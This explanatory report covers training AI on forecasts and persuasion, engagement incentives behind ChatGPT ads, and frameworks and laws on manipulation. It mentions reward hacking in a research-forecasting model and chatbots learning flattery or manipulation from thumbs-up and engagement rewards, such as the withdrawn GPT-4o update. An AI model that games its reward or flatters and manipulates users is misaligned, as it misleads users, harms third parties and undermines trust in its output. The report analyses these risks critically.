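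When a system learns from its actions, it generally sees the result of what it did but not what the alternatives would have produced. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of sending a message to one unit. The result shows whether that unit was the right choice, but not which other unit would have been right instead. A system that sends thousands of messages can try every unit and learn from the averages, but the bus company may negotiate only once every two years.

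A firm that advises many employers would have more data. Suppose it has records of 500 pay negotiations a year for ten years. The table uses assumed proportions to estimate how many of those negotiations would help compare the two offers.

| Negotiations | Number left |
|---|---|
| All on record | 5,000 |
| At least two years old, so the result is known | 4,000 |
| Similar employer and union (one in five) | 800 |
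| Employer could realistically have made either offer (one in five) | 160 |
| Recent enough that unions still respond in the same way (half) | 80 |

If half of these 80 employers opened firmly, the adviser has 40 observations of each offer. Under the formula used earlier for clicks and surveys, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent requires about 400 observations of each. The adviser gains about 20 usable negotiations a year, so collecting 800 would take about 40 years, and the unions would have changed their habits long before then. At the earlier estimate of $4.29 per conversation, a developer could measure attitude change in 800 people for about $3,400.

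Waiting years for outcomes also yields few results in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the institute could score their forecasts on 38 near-term questions.

Some companies make the same kind of decision thousands of times. A supermarket chain can try two prices in randomly chosen shops and soon learn which earns more. This kind of experiment isn't practical for mergers or peace treaties, because nobody would choose one at random.

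### Training on forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score than decisions because a forecast usually doesn't affect the event. Once the result is known, a developer can tell how well any other forecast would have done. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, forecasting 70 per cent gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Training on the Brier score therefore rewards honest uncertainty, whereas training on approval can reward misplaced confidence.

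Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, consider it too slow to wait for events during training. They instead used past events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model still had to predict them. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with known answers. Over 40 per cent of the questions they first selected contained the answer, and training on uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting.

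In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. They gave the model related headlines from before the forecast date, had it output a probability, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. They presented the questions in date order, and used each only once because repetition would have let the model memorise the results.

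The trained model scored an average of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions, with seven forecasts combined for each (lower is better). It had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Reinforcement learning on resolved events can therefore improve forecasts. Polymarket's prices, which reflect what bettors collectively know, were still clearly better than any of the models, at 0.151.

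The training was also prone to failure. Turtel and colleagues first used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. With this method, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

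*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how dividing by the standard deviation can distort forecasts. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster closely around 70 per cent, the correct probability. A small change in the forecast then alters the score about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The division removes this difference, so the cases in which the event doesn't happen count for too little. Training then pulls the forecast towards about 84 per cent, and the distortion grows as the forecast rises. When Turtel and colleagues trained their model without the division, only 7.9 per cent of its forecasts were so extreme, but some of its answers broke down into a mixture of Chinese and English.

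Later projects have made the task more realistic. Ye and colleagues had a model search for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. The model's favoured outcome was correct on 50.5 per cent of test questions, up from 41.6 per cent. In one version the model kept notes between dates, but training gave it no credit for early notes that improved later forecasts, so it was not directly rewarded for a kind of patience that long-range strategy requires.

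*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Each evening, the system saved a model's forecasts on questions due to resolve the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. It looked up the answers 24 hours later and then updated the model. All three models tested improved over successive rounds. A delay alone therefore doesn't prevent training if a developer can store the forecasts and collect hundreds of new results every day. With a two-year delay, however, a developer could complete few rounds of training before the model was obsolete.

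### How good AI forecasters have become

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants had to forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

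The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares success in such contests to exhibition results. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a closer comparison by Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be due to chance, and four of them beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

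These contests provide good evidence about forecasting over weeks or months. The Cup lasts four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although nobody has had time to test this rigorously. Chandak and colleagues found that training made their model's forecasts of events up to 2028 more consistent with one another. Consistency tends to go with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

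### From forecasts to decisions

The bus company needs to know how its choice of offer would change the chance of a strike. A forecast for each offer can be accurate and still lead to the wrong choice. For example, employers in a strong bargaining position might usually make firm offers, while those in a weak position usually make generous ones.

| Employer's position | Firm offers | Strikes after firm offers | Generous offers | Strikes after generous offers |
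|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Weak | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

A firm offer makes a strike more likely for both kinds of employer. But a model without information about an employer's position would get its best Brier score by forecasting a 16 per cent chance of a strike after a firm offer and 25 per cent after a generous one. An employer who relied on these forecasts to avoid a strike would choose the firm offer, which raises the risk.

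Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a possible solution. An AI could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, including the employer's position, and compare cases that differ only in the decision. No study has yet shown how well this works. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary questions.

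A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by using cases where someone has tried both options. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will do better, although early runs suffered from reward hacking. This task is closer to choosing a strategy than forecasting an election is. Researchers can often test both ideas on the same problem, which isn't possible for a decision such as whether a country should sign a treaty.

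### Simulated businesses and games

A developer can rerun a simulation to see how a different decision would have turned out. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, and its score is the money it has at the end. This measures whether a model can pursue a goal through a long series of decisions without losing track. But the model doesn't have to decide which goal is worth pursuing, and the designers or another language model determine how its suppliers and customers behave.

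The board game Diplomacy tests how well a model deals with rivals. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and each needs allies to win, though an ally may betray them. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played the game well against people in an online league. Its developers kept its planning close to the way people play, because a system that learns only from games against itself can adopt habits that human allies don't share. Diplomacy rewards persuasion and strategy together, which weakens the claim that only persuasion has a usable score. However, every player knows the map and the conditions for winning, which is rarely true in foreign policy.

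The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to distinguish causes from coincidences. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it made. A developer could use the same method to reward good decisions. Nobody knows whether a model trained this way would also negotiate a better pay deal, and finding out would require the slow real-world observations that the game was meant to replace.

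### Whether judgement improves without its own signal

A lack of direct training may matter little if judgement improves along with general capability. Recent progress in AI forecasting offers some support for this. The Hindustan Times attributes much of that progress to companies' spending on larger language models, and says it is unclear whether the forecasting companies' additional techniques were decisive. Astral Codex Ten puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasters. Since chatbots also became expert persuaders without dedicated training, neither forecasting nor persuasion seems to depend entirely on being rewarded directly.

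We don't know how far this progress extends beyond contest questions. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance in the summer of 2026 of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. These underestimates may reflect one large mistake that affected many related forecasts, or the usual reliance on past rates may work badly for AI. If the second explanation is right, forecasts would be least reliable about the changes society most needs to prepare for.

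Cheap forecasts could improve human judgement too. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could afford to examine many more options at that price. But Telling the Future suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than producing them. A minister who receives an accurate forecast still has to decide which risks are worth taking, and may ignore the forecast.

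### Persuasion over months and years

A lasting influence campaign also needs strategic judgement. Suppose a group wants voters to accept a higher pension age within five years. It has to decide whom to approach first, when to stay quiet and how to respond when unions start their own campaign. These decisions are as hard to score as the bus company's offer. A chatbot trained on immediate reactions might therefore learn to win single conversations without learning to run a campaign. In the experiments with debaters, most of the AI's effect faded within months.

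Short-range persuasion can still be dangerous. An effect needs to last only a few minutes to make someone transfer money, and only a day to change a vote. A chatbot that talks with people every day can also renew an effect before it fades. The chatbot's lack of long-range judgement gives little protection when a person provides the strategy, such as a campaign manager who chooses the audience and timing and leaves the conversations to the chatbot.

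### Persuasion that helps people

The same skill can correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence. On average, people believed the theory less afterwards, and the reduction was still there two months later. It may have lasted because the conversations addressed each person's own reasons, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The later experiment with 955 people suggests that the effect doesn't depend on trust in machines.

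A developer could reward a chatbot for talking people out of conspiracy theories more safely than for political persuasion, because fact-checkers can confirm many of the claims. The reward would have to include that check. If it depended only on how far belief fell, the chatbot could get just as much reward for talking people out of believing in a real conspiracy.

Approval can also help people reach agreement if it comes from people who disagree with each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and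 shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

Participants preferred these statements to those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided after the discussion. Flattering one member would not have worked well, because a statement had to appeal to people on both sides. But the reward model predicted only what people would endorse, and a group can agree on a bad plan. If a group agreed on a childcare plan, for example, finding out whether it worked would take years.

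## Who has reason to train on these signals, and what restrains them

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find statements that people on both sides of an argument would accept. Most organisations that run chatbots have narrower aims and will tend to reward their chatbots for reactions that bring the organisation money or support.

A company funded by subscriptions earns the same from a customer who chats for ten minutes a day as from one who chats for three hours, but spends more on computing for the second. It gains when people renew, so it has reason to reward satisfaction and return visits. A company that sells advertising can show more ads when conversations are longer. In Chai's month-long test, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company that moves from subscriptions to advertising may also prefer a different reward.

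| Who | Reactions they can count | What they would gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company with subscribers | Thumbs-up, return visits, renewals | Fewer cancellations | Renewals are slow and depend on much besides the replies |
| Chatbot company with advertising | The same, plus ad clicks and purchases | More ads seen, and a higher price for each | Users may leave if they distrust the answers |
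| Companion app | Conversation length, return visits | Attached users who keep paying | Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots |
| Advertiser | Clicks, purchases | More sales from the same spending | Too few sales to learn from alone |
| Political campaign | Donations, signatures, survey answers | Money, volunteers and perhaps votes | Ballots are secret |
| Fraudster | Payments | The victim's money | Few successes to learn from |

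The published examples of training on live reactions, such as Chai's companion app and Meta's ad writer, come from companies. A single shop, with so few sales, would struggle to copy Meta, but a platform can pool the results of thousands of shops. A national campaign could afford the surveys needed to train a reward model on attitude change.

A fraudster only wants the victim's payment, so it doesn't matter what the victim thinks a week later. A gang could make up for its shortage of data by training a model on simulated listeners. It could also use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, so promises by the large AI companies would hardly restrain it.

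### Advertising inside ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October OpenAI extended them to a total of 89 countries, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). The more expensive plans remain ad-free.

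A billion dollars a year is still small for a product with more than a billion weekly users. It is less than a dollar per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Advertisers also have doubts. In Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*, one agency executive says the return on investment "just hasn't been there for the most part". OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to make its ads work better.

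Most ad campaigns on ChatGPT are now billed by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase. OpenAI gives advertisers tracking tools that report what people do on the advertiser's website, and it selects ads partly by their expected outcomes. So it already collects the kinds of reactions that Meta and Alibaba used for training.

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and can talk with users who click an ad. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI builds each agent from the business's instructions and product list and keeps the transcripts, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation,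 called the early results promising, particularly the depth of the conversations.

OpenAI could now collect sales conversations, and what each customer did next, from a large number of businesses. It is unclear whether OpenAI trains the agents on sales or on how long people talk to them. The potential harm may also be growing, because a persuasive conversation about a loan can do more damage than one about a sofa. Financial services' share of American spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2 per cent in April to 13 per cent in September, according to figures in Digiday's *In graphic detail*.

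### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI says in its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises there that ads will not influence answers and that trust and user experience come before revenue. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it prioritized satisfaction, completed tasks and usefulness, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

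The promise about time directly concerns training, but it covers only one signal. OpenAI could still reward satisfaction, which a thumbs-up records, and return visits, which the company has confirmed it watches. Even the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which rewarded thumbs-up clicks, would have been consistent with the promise.

The separation of ads from answers could matter more. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that a language model called the orchestrator chooses the ads, and that OpenAI trains it to consider an ad's usefulness to the user before its value to the advertiser. If ad revenue never enters the reward for ChatGPT's answers, clicks on ads can't teach it to steer people towards products. But answers that bring people back to ChatGPT also lead them to see more ads, so OpenAI still has some incentive to please them. Outsiders also have to rely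 on OpenAI's own account of how it trains both systems.

OpenAI justifies advertising as the way to offer ChatGPT to people who will never pay for it. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Shomair says the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its trial of ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is somewhat reassuring about the ads, but trust measures would be a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because flattery can raise trust.

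### Company thresholds for dangerous persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a severe risk, alongside cyberattacks. It was one of four categories in the trial version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for such risks. A model would reach the highest level of concern if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk through its published rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may well need a society-wide response, but that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

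Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the same version of the framework also dropped the requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune (2025) reported. Those tests can show what further training would bring out in a model, such as a skill at persuasion that it doesn't display at first.

OpenAI dated the new framework 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. The old category might not have stopped that update either, because it covered models that talk people into things, while the updated model mostly agreed with what people already thought.

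Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's rules in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can catch an influence operation in which hundreds of accounts spread the same story, but it is less suited to detecting a chatbot that has learned to flatter, because no user is breaking a rule.

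Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a manipulation threshold in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) applies it to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still marks the threshold as exploratory. In 2026 the company added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation.

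Google DeepMind tests each new model against its thresholds before the first public release. It also checks later versions at the end of a post-training run, which should include any model just trained on user ratings. But this check relies largely on general benchmarks, and short versions of the specialised tests are optional. A chatbot can become much more ingratiating without improving at mathematics or coding, so the company might see no reason to run a full test.

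The threshold also concerns people who misuse a model, not a company whose own training makes its chatbot manipulative. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that crosses the threshold to the public, but not before developing it further. Google recommends less protection for such a model's weights than for those of a model that could automate AI research, reasoning that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

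### What the law reaches

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in this way. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, which matters because training on approval can produce manipulation that nobody planned. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques from human feedback.

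Even so, the ban applies to the systems that companies sell or use, not to the rewards used to train them. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot's techniques impaired people's decisions and caused significant harm, or were likely to cause it. A regulator might be able to show this for a chatbot that encouraged gamblers to bet, but probably not for one that told millions of people they were right about a quarrel. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

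The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. This is why OpenAI's newer framework uses the term "harmful manipulation". The code requires signatories to examine what their models can do and how people might use them, but it doesn't forbid training on any particular reward.

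The AI Act comes closest to regulating the training signal in its documentation rules. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" and show it to regulators on request. A regulator could therefore find out that a company rewards a model for thumbs-up clicks or return visits, but the rules would not give the public that information or require the company to stop.

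American state laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate what the user sees. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's similar law also requires disclosures and a suicide procedure. An operator could obey all these rules and still train its chatbot to make conversations as long as possible.

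An early draft of California's SB 243 would have gone further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The clause still covered the chatbot's behaviour rather than its training, but training on conversation length would have been hard to reconcile with it. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

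### Whether customers correct the problem

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid flattery. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of users' first complaints, far faster than a regulator could have acted. Customers who can check the results put even more pressure on companies. For example, a firm that pays for a coding assistant soon notices if the code fails, however much the assistant praises its engineers.

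Rivals can also profit from distrust. In early 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts in which a trainer and a therapist interrupted their advice to promote products. AdExchanger reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose by 11 per cent after the game. Some people may have switched because they feared biased advice, but any Super Bowl advert would probably have raised downloads. The adverts were also about sponsorship, which people dislike more readily than praise.

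Complaints work only against flattery that people notice, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people can mistake flattery for objective advice. Customers can also press a company to keep a warmer chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the older model for subscribers within days, though warmth may not have been the only thing they missed.

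Some of the harm from flattery also falls on people who aren't customers and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription. If a chatbot assures a man that he owes his sister no apology, the answer harms his sister, but he may be pleased with it and renew his subscription.

If only one company made its chatbot franker, it could lose users to its competitors. Google DeepMind makes the related argument that some of its safety measures will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. A rule against rewarding conversation length or unchecked approval would remove the franker company's disadvantage if it applied to every company, but regulators would need access to training records to enforce it.
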